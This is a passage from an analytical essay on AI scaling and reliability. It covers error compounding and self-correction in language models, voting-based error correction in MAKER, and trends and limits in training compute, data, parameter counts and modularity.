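Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more favourable conclusion about scale from an even simpler task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was a failure to carry out instructions.

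All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a single-step benchmark would have rated most of them about equal. Large differences appeared over many turns, with larger models consistently lasting longer than smaller ones. Even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. As the compounding formula implies, small gains in accuracy per step become large gains in the length of task a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues argue that this fits the growth measured by the evaluation group METR. Combining several outputs from a small model did not reproduce the advantage of a large one.

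Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so an earlier mistake didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

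Larger models did better in long conversations, but size did not help when the history contained errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, yet they deteriorated with errors in it. This result directly supports the earlier idea that mistakes in a text lead to more mistakes, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

### Checking without outside help

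A model could correct such errors by checking its own work, but in 2023 this mostly failed. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round and 89.0 percent after two. Several other wordings of the request also lowered the models' scores.

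In earlier reports of successful self-correction, the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. Debate among copies of a model scored 83.0 percent with nine responses per question, while a simple majority vote over the same number scored 88.2 percent.

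Self-correction is difficult partly because an accurate model has few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 questions, and it first got 191 right and 9 wrong. A review that fixed all 9 errors would still lower the score if it spoiled more than 9 of the 191 correct answers, or about 5 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, the limit would be about 1 percent. As a model becomes more accurate, its review must spoil a smaller share of correct answers to avoid lowering the score. A version of premise 3 therefore holds, though it depends on accuracy and not on size itself.

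Accurate external feedback makes a model more likely to correct its errors because it provides information the model didn't have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test with a wrong expected value can push each revision further from correct code. It also notes that newer models may differ from those of 2023 in how much self-correction helps or hurts.

### What reinforcement learning changed

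Training on text teaches a model to continue the text it is given, even when that text contains errors. Reinforcement learning can favour recovery, because an attempt that makes an error, corrects it and reaches the right answer earns the same reward as one that made no errors.

Results since 2025 fit this account. Sinha and colleagues repeated their rewritten-history test on Qwen3 models trained to reason, and accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary without writing out its work, whereas R1, which reasons first, managed over 100. The researchers then measured the longest sum each leading model of 2025 got right at least 80 percent of the time. The last column below converts that length into an error rate per number, assuming that errors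 are independent and never corrected.

| Model | Numbers added in one reply | Implied error rate per number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

It is less clear how much of this is correction. The Qwen3 reasoning models didn't refer back to their old answers, so they weren't repairing them. Models without reasoning also did better when the researchers deleted the history, so the reasoning models may have avoided self-conditioning by ignoring their mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy, and slightly reduced incoherence in every model they tested except Sonnet 4. They suspect that backtracking and error correction are responsible, but the developers don't publish how the budgets work.

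Critics doubt that reinforcement learning adds much ability. Zheng and colleagues cite Yue and co-workers (2025), who found that on many tasks a model without this training solves nearly as many problems if it gets enough attempts. This matters less for reliability, because someone who asks once and acts on the answer gains a lot if the model goes from being right occasionally to being right nearly every time.

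Asking a model to correct a finished answer can still make the answer worse. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy past a certain point. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which self-correction lowered scores on harder benchmarks.

Li (2026) provides the most direct support for premise 2. As *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises the finding, weaker models fix a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the stronger models' errors "run deeper". If this holds widely, self-correction lags behind ability, as premise 2 describes.

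But a strong model's errors are harder to repair, because it has already got the easy questions right. Suppose a weak model gets 40 questions in 100 wrong and repairs half of them, while a strong model gets 10 wrong and repairs a fifth. The strong model has the worse repair rate, but it ends with 8 errors and the weak one with 20. Again, the important question is whether the remaining errors are few enough for the task.

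### Agents that repeat a failed call

Good feedback isn't always enough either. When an agent's tool call fails, the software running the agent normally adds the call and the error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how this affects six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. When the models chose among four candidate calls, their average probability of choosing the faulty one rose from 0.06 before it failed to 0.54 after they had seen it fail.

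The error messages were accurate, so the feedback was not at fault. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call, and most of the effect remained. About 83 percent of the effect came from the presence of the call in the transcript, as the models tended to copy the call.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability of a repeat almost unchanged. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three-quarters of the effect. Gumaan also let one model, with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks, always choosing its most likely next token:

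| Treatment of the failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the transcript | 31% | 42% |
| Keep it and forbid repeats in the instructions | 24% | 58% |
| Replace it with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Delete it and try again | 80% | 33% |
| Keep it and block the exact text | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure made repetition much worse, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake, and a model without randomness makes the same choice again. Blocking the text nearly ended repetition, but the model solved no more tasks because it still had no correct alternative. With only 24 tasks, the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

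The effect is weaker in larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, the probability of repeating the failed call was 0.88 at 135 million parameters, 0.75 at 360 million and 0.48 at 1.7 billion. The larger models copied less but made no better use of the error message. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because leaving out a single model can move it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in much larger models, which is another reason for caution, although they measured new mistakes rather than exact repeats.

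### A million steps without an error

If a model's own history causes it to make errors, a developer can hide that history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives every step of a task to a fresh model call and corrects errors by voting.

They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, and D disks take at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Earlier tests had asked a reasoning model to write out the whole solution, and success collapsed beyond five or six disks, or 31 to 63 moves. MAKER attempted 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, it does the following:

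1. It sends the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts identical replies as votes and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position on to the next call.

The arithmetic of the vote is simple if every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Let p be the chance that a reply is right. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the vote picks the wrong answer is therefore

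1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

At 99 percent accuracy, the odds that a single reply is right are 99 to 1. A lead of 3 raises the odds to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, and a lead of 4 raises them to 99⁴, or about 96 million to 1.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Errors expected in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
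| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from 3 votes to 4 takes a third more votes and makes errors about a hundred times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, the same slow growth as in von Neumann's bundles of wires. Error correction is easier in MAKER than in von Neumann's machine because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts.

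Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training. Its error rate on this task was around one in a thousand, so a lead of 3 was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The total cost is approximately

cost ≈ c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

where c is the price of one reply, s the number of steps and v the share of replies that MAKER doesn't discard. This formula favours cheap models. Raising accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would lower the lead needed for a 95 percent chance of success from 3 to 2. The more accurate model is then worth using only if each reply costs less than one and a half times as much. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the models tested, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost among the proprietary ones.

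Small steps are essential to MAKER. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy each, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely right, and MAKER would need several of those to agree. By the researchers' formula, the whole task would cost about 17,000 times as much as with single moves. Sinha and colleagues may have gained little from majority voting because they voted on the results of many steps at once.

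The calculation also assumes that wrong votes are independent, which Meyerson and colleagues checked in two ways. In two runs over the same 10,000 sample moves, no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so this rules out only strong dependence. The full run was a better test. Before MAKER discarded suspicious replies, the first two votes were both wrong on noticeably more moves than independence would predict. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, and badly formatted ones often came from the same confused reasoning. Discarding both kinds removed many of the shared errors, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

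On other tasks, models that make different errors may be much harder to find. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different model families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so even a vote among models from different companies can fail.

The most serious objection to MAKER is that people did the difficult part by dividing the puzzle into moves, writing the strategy into every prompt and deciding what each call needed to know. A short conventional program also solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say that they wanted to test execution, not insight. Few valuable tasks divide into steps so cleanly. A lawyer drafting a contract or an engineer tracing a fault doesn't know the steps in advance, and two good answers to the same step may not match word for word. Voting also increases errors on any step that the model gets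 wrong more often than right.

Dividing the work can also create new errors. According to *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025), a central design question is whether the gains from specialised agents outweigh the failures caused by poor coordination between them. MAKER mostly avoids this problem because each call needs only the current position of the disks.

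Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate how tasks are split. In a preliminary extension, some model calls generate ways to split a problem in two, and others vote on them. The team reports promising results on multiplying large numbers, a problem already known to split into small steps.

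## Measured growth in size, data, compute, correction and structure

Premises 1 and 2 are about rates of growth, so testing them requires a year-by-year record of what developers have built. The record for computing power is fairly good. The record for parameter counts has had large gaps since about 2023, when the leading companies stopped publishing them. Nobody keeps a record for error correction or modularity, so the best available numbers are indirect measures.

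### Training compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). This estimate tracks the five models with the most training compute at any time and has a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold a year. The choice of models makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of four- to fivefold a year for all notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models within leading companies.

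Most of the largest developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes three methods, including counting operations from a model's design and training data (6 × parameters × tokens) and working from the hardware. To illustrate the hardware method, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a plan to train the South Korean model for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if training used 40 percent of that speed, the run would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

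When neither method works, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows. This method is the weakest of the three, because a model that scores well thanks to better training techniques will look as if it used more compute than it did.

The trend is less certain for the last year or so. Epoch AI's research overview, which links to survey data from July 2026, still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so growth of fivefold a year would have brought the record to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. Companies may well have done larger runs that outsiders can't confirm.

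### Training tokens

Leading models now train for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens, but Stanford HAI warns that recent figures are incomplete. Thompson (2026), an analyst who tracks over 800 models, lists 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 30.5 trillion for Kimi K2.6, both Chinese models from April 2026. Some of the token counts in his tables are his own estimates.

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 24 times as many four years later, a growth rate of roughly 2.2-fold a year. This matches the Chinchilla formula, in which a fivefold increase in compute should multiply both parameters and tokens by about √5, or 2.2.

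Most of this growth seems to have come early, though. Thompson gives about 20 trillion tokens for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 30 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. From GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the token count grew only about 30 percent a year. The evidence for a slowdown is tentative, because this compares models from different developers and OpenAI has not disclosed its figures. Still, premise 1 is less secure for data than for compute.

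DeepSeek-V4-Pro also shows how training compute can grow without using more parameters per token. It is a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Only active parameters count in the compute formula, so training on 33 trillion tokens took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 16 times as many as Chinchilla, which used all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, so the increase came entirely from training on more text.

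### Why parameter estimates disagree

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, and GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion in March 2023. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that later models were smaller, with about 200 billion parameters in GPT-4o and about 400 billion in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Erdil, then at Epoch AI, inferred these sizes from prices and speeds, since a smaller model is cheaper and faster to run. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of the cost of running GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on chips that rent for $3 an hour. He estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned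 that this could easily be off by a factor of two, partly because OpenAI's profit margin is unknown.

Developers had good reasons to shrink their models. After ChatGPT became popular, running a model cost more relative to training it, so training a smaller one on more text saved money. The Chinchilla results also favored smaller models trained on more text. Developers had also learned to train small models to imitate large ones, and reasoning models write so many tokens per answer that each token has to be cheap. Erdil expected the shrinking to stop. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4, and then a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in three years.

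The market research firm Omdia sees an even longer plateau. In April 2026 it estimated that frontier models had grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2021, Cyprus Mail reported. Five percent a year compounds to about 28 percent over five years. Omdia links the slowdown to agents, which get part of their performance from tools that run on ordinary processors.

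Such a figure depends heavily on which model the count starts from. The largest version of Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had about 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has now. Counting from GPT-3 instead gives a ninefold increase.

Facts offer another way to estimate size. A model can't work out the year in which a minor college opened, so it has to have stored it, and earlier experiments put the storage capacity of a network at roughly two to four bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this to estimate the size of closed models in three steps:

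1. Write 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, from national capitals to little-cited computer scientists.
2. Put them to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fit a line. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score.
3. Read the line backwards to turn a closed model's score into a size.

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent of the test questions correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li's estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The intervals are wide because one percentage point on the test changes the estimated size by about 16 percent, and only two of the models of known size have more than about a trillion parameters.

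Scoring choices matter even more. Li's first version, in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the code and found two problems. Each wrong answer lost a point, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models, which guess a lot, and made the fitted line of score against size too flat, so high scores translated into enormous sizes. About 9 percent of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence treat the drop as evidence that the method is fragile, and don't take the new figure as the model's true size.

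Li's revised version removes 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. But without the penalty, a model scores the same for declining to answer as for answering wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Opus appears to shrink from about 890 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 240 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer models declining more often.

Companies occasionally disclose figures that can be used to check these estimates. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the 3 trillion in Grok 3 and Grok 4 (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). Li's estimates for the two older models, 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, are too low, but both intervals include 3 trillion. Newer xAI models are not always larger. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), a vendor's blog post, quotes Musk as saying in July 2026 that the next model would have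 2 trillion parameters, up from 1.5 trillion in the one behind Grok 4.5. The analysts at TechInsights (2026) estimate 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 but don't explain how they got that figure.

| Basis of the estimate | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published counts (Stanford HAI) | Near 1 trillion for three years | Leading US companies have stopped publishing |
| Price and speed (Erdil) | 200 to 400 billion for two flagships in late 2024 | Profit margins are unknown |
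| Frontier growth rate (Omdia) | About 5% a year since 2021 | Sensitive to the starting model |
| Stored facts (Li) | 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 in 2026 | Wide intervals, and refusals lower the estimate |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, partly because Erdil described a low point in 2024, while Li's largest models came out in 2026. Published counts also leave out the companies most likely to have the largest models. The methods depend on different quantities, too. The price of a token depends mostly on active parameters, but Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge follows total parameters more closely. A company can therefore raise Li's estimate a great deal, with little effect on the price, by adding experts without using more of them for each token.

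Model size still appears to have grown by roughly 36 percent a year, from GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters to Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, though Li's interval allows anything from a slight decline to a doubling each year. If we use Li's questions to estimate both sizes, GPT-4 scores about the same as an open model with 630 billion parameters, which implies that size nearly doubled each year. Even that rate is much slower than the growth of compute.

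It may be hard to store more facts in a model without adding parameters. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant improvement over time in factual knowledge at a given model size. Benjamin and Lawrence tried several ways to overturn the first version of this result and couldn't. Reasoning at a fixed size has improved a lot, which explains how the flagship models of 2024 could be smaller and still better. A developer who wants more facts has to add parameters or connect the model to a search tool.

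### Spending on correction

The compute used for reinforcement learning is the closest measure of how much training goes into error correction, because reinforcement learning also rewards attempts that recover from a mistake. In early 2025, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it to train R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model. This was 3.75 percent of the compute for the initial training on text, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The paper also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

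Both jumps took less than a year, so reinforcement learning compute grew faster than total training compute. It can't do so for long. If the initial training stayed the same, ten times R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would take up 27 percent of total training compute, and a hundred times would take up 79 percent. After that, reinforcement learning could hardly grow faster than the total.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best share of a fixed compute budget to give to reinforcement learning rather than initial training. That share rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. If larger models follow the same pattern, this gives some support to premise 3, because a growing system would need to devote a growing share of its training compute to reinforcement learning. But these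 models are tiny by current standards, and performance changes little when the share is somewhat above or below the best value.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) breaks down the cost. Generating attempts took 43.8 percent, updating the model took 43.5 percent, and verifying the attempts by grading them took 12.7 percent, or about $330,000. During this training, the model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6. No comparable figure exists for grading costs in earlier models, so nobody can tell whether the share spent on grading is growing.

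Spending on reinforcement learning is an imprecise measure of error correction. It includes the cost of teaching a model to use tools, follow a format and get the answer right the first time, none of which repairs an error. It also leaves out the people and programs that check a model's work after release.

### Compute and agents at work

Inference compute per task is another possible stand-in for error correction, because checking and retrying use extra tokens. It has fallen for tasks of fixed difficulty. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) relays these results from Epoch AI. Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, since GPT-5.2 may use more operations per token.

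OpenAI researchers' total use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That rate can't continue, since it would mean a roughly 4,000-fold increase in a year. Agents probably use more compute on the longer tasks that people now give them, but nobody publishes data over time on compute per task for the hardest work at each date.

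Generating more tokens also doesn't necessarily mean more correction. A model may use them to explore a harder problem, or it may wander. Hägele and colleagues found that models were less consistent when they reasoned for longer. Extended reasoning helps little with factual questions, because a model can't recall a fact it never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found that it raised the average score by only 2.3 points, with no gain on the most obscure questions.

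Records are even worse for systems of several agents and verifiers. One indirect measure is how much agent work the world's AI chips could support, given their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Omdia expects data centres to move towards one ordinary processor for every AI chip, because agents run so many tools. Both figures concern what the hardware can support, so an agent that writes code without testing it counts as much as one that sends every change to an independent reviewer.

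### Active and total parameters

The only proxy for modularity with several years of data is the share of a mixture-of-experts model that is active for each token. The early data point in the table below, Mixtral 8x7B, comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Total parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 13 billion | 47 billion | 28% |
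| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5.1 billion | 117 billion | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 17 billion | 397 billion | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 3.1% |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 33 billion | 688 billion | 4.8% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against confusing the share of parameters in use with the share of experts in use. One Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters activates 8 of its 128 experts, or 6.25 percent, but uses about 10 percent of its parameters, because some parts of the network process every token.

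The share of parameters that are active fell ninefold between Mixtral and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with most of the drop in 2024. Designers are still adding experts. A.X K2 has 256 per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, with the same number of active parameters. But the active share seems to be settling at 3 to 5 percent, roughly what one would expect given memory and communication overhead.

By this measure, structure has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year since Mixtral, compared with fivefold a year for training compute. The measure is also a very poor guide to whether the parts are independent. EMO shows this most clearly. It has the same architecture as the standard model that Wang and colleagues compared it with, and each has about 1 billion of 14 billion parameters active, yet EMO's scores fell far less when the researchers removed most of the experts. A better measure would be how much of a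 system a developer can replace without changing how the rest behaves, but no one has tracked that over time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Overall AI progress sped up in late 2024. It should have slowed down if error correction were falling behind badly enough to matter. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each benchmark, a curve gives a model's expected score at any level of the index, so models from different years can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, so the upward trend is not built in.

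Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without extended reasoning and another to those with it:

| Record-setting models | Period | First and last score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 without extended reasoning, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 126.2 to 137.6 | 6 |
| 13 with extended reasoning, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | September 2024 to June 2026 | 136.6 to 162.5 | 14 |

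The data for these lines date from 1 September 2026, when no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score and the record was nearly three points below the trend line. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also changed the statistical method in November, though its dashboard still shows 14 points a year.

Training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, since Epoch AI fits a single fivefold trend to the period since 2020. The dates alone don't prove that reasoning caused it either, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and training data and methods also changed in those years.

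Pairs of models with the same number of parameters are more informative. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scores 139.7 on the index, while V3 scores 133.1. The 6.6-point difference is more than a year of progress on the older trend. R1's training had other stages besides reinforcement learning, but if its reinforcement learning used about as much compute as R1-Zero's, most of that gain came from a few percent more training compute. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version trained for extended reasoning scores 144.8, and the other scores 139.0. In both pairs, the 90 percent intervals don't overlap.

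Something other than size therefore produced large gains. They might come from correction, or only from the extra computation a reasoning model does before it answers. The index can't separate these explanations because benchmarks score the final answer. A correct answer gets the same credit whether the model caught a mistake, never made one, worked through the problem step by step, or guessed.

GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score with 5 million tokens instead of 43 million, which counts against the view that reasoning is just another way to use compute. Training seems to have made each token more useful, though a larger model could have the same effect. Settling the question would require planting errors in the reasoning of successive models and recording how often each model repairs them. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test, but their reasoning models seemed to ignore old mistakes rather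 than fix them.

The index is also a poor guide to dependability. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the top two on the index, met its standard for an employee.

### Which years fit the claim

The claim describes 2019 to 2022 well. Parameters, data and compute all grew very fast, and the main method was to train a larger network to predict text. These systems had almost nothing like von Neumann's continual checking. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2023 to review its own reasoning, its scores fell.

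In 2023 and most of 2024, compute and data kept growing, but flagship models became several times smaller while the index rose from 126 to about 133. This is one of the observations that count against premise 1 as a statement about size, data and compute together. Correction still lagged in those years, as far as anyone can tell.

Premise 2 has been hard to defend for spending on correction since September 2024. Reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold within months at two leading companies, faster than total training compute, and the hardware for running agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Growth has been this fast partly because it started from a low base. Spending figures don't show whether the correction that developers get for their money has kept up.

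The claim is better supported for modularity. Networks have become much sparser, but the only evidence on whether their parts work independently comes from experiments like EMO, which produced usable modules only after a deliberate change to standard training. Agents and tools have clear boundaries, so most of the growth in modularity since 2024 has probably been outside the network.

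## Limits of data, chips, power and money

If training compute grows fivefold a year for five more years, the largest run will be about 3,000 times the size of today's. No physical input grows that fast for long, so scaling at the current rate will eventually end. There is little reason to dispute this part of premise 4. It is harder to say which input will run short first, how soon, and whether developers can replace it with something else.

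### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough for training, allowing for some text to be used more than once. Epoch AI's summary gives a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would be training on the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text. The forecast has already changed since 2022, when an earlier version of the analysis predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

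DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens in April 2026, about a ninth of the central estimate of the stock. The table gives rough updated estimates of when a model would use the whole stock if training sets grow from there at the long-run rate since Chinchilla (2.2-fold a year) or the slower rate since GPT-4o (30 percent a year).

| Usable stock | At 2.2-fold growth a year | At 30% growth a year |
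|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2027 | 2030 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2029 | 2034 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 2030 | 2039 |

At the faster rate, tripling the stock of text postpones the shortage by only 17 months. The slower rate gives developers much more time, but it may be an early sign of the shortage if they are already struggling to find good text. It may also mean they now get more from reinforcement learning. Public data isn't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

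New writing won't help much. Web text grows about 3 percent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Three percent of 300 trillion tokens is 9 trillion, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek used for one model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the shortage as already acute for some kinds of text, including good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English.

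### Using the same text again

A developer can also train on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the best-known result, from 2023. Up to about four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as fresh text, further passes help until about the sixteenth, and the gains end at around forty.

Kim and colleagues found that repeating training data can also make models worse. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with as much compute as the models could use. With standard methods, too many passes over the text or too many parameters eventually worsened predictions on unseen text, because the models memorised the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The formula from the 2023 study doesn't account for this, and the study excluded most of the runs where it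 happened before fitting the curve.

The remedy was a much stronger form of weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Size soon stops mattering on so little text. At 1.4 billion parameters the first term is already down to about 0.04, which is all that an infinitely large model could still gain.

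Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Three models of 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 that the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation is that each model learns different features of the same text, so the group uses more of what the text contains. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match all their improvements combined. Running many models takes a lot of computation, but one small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the benefit.

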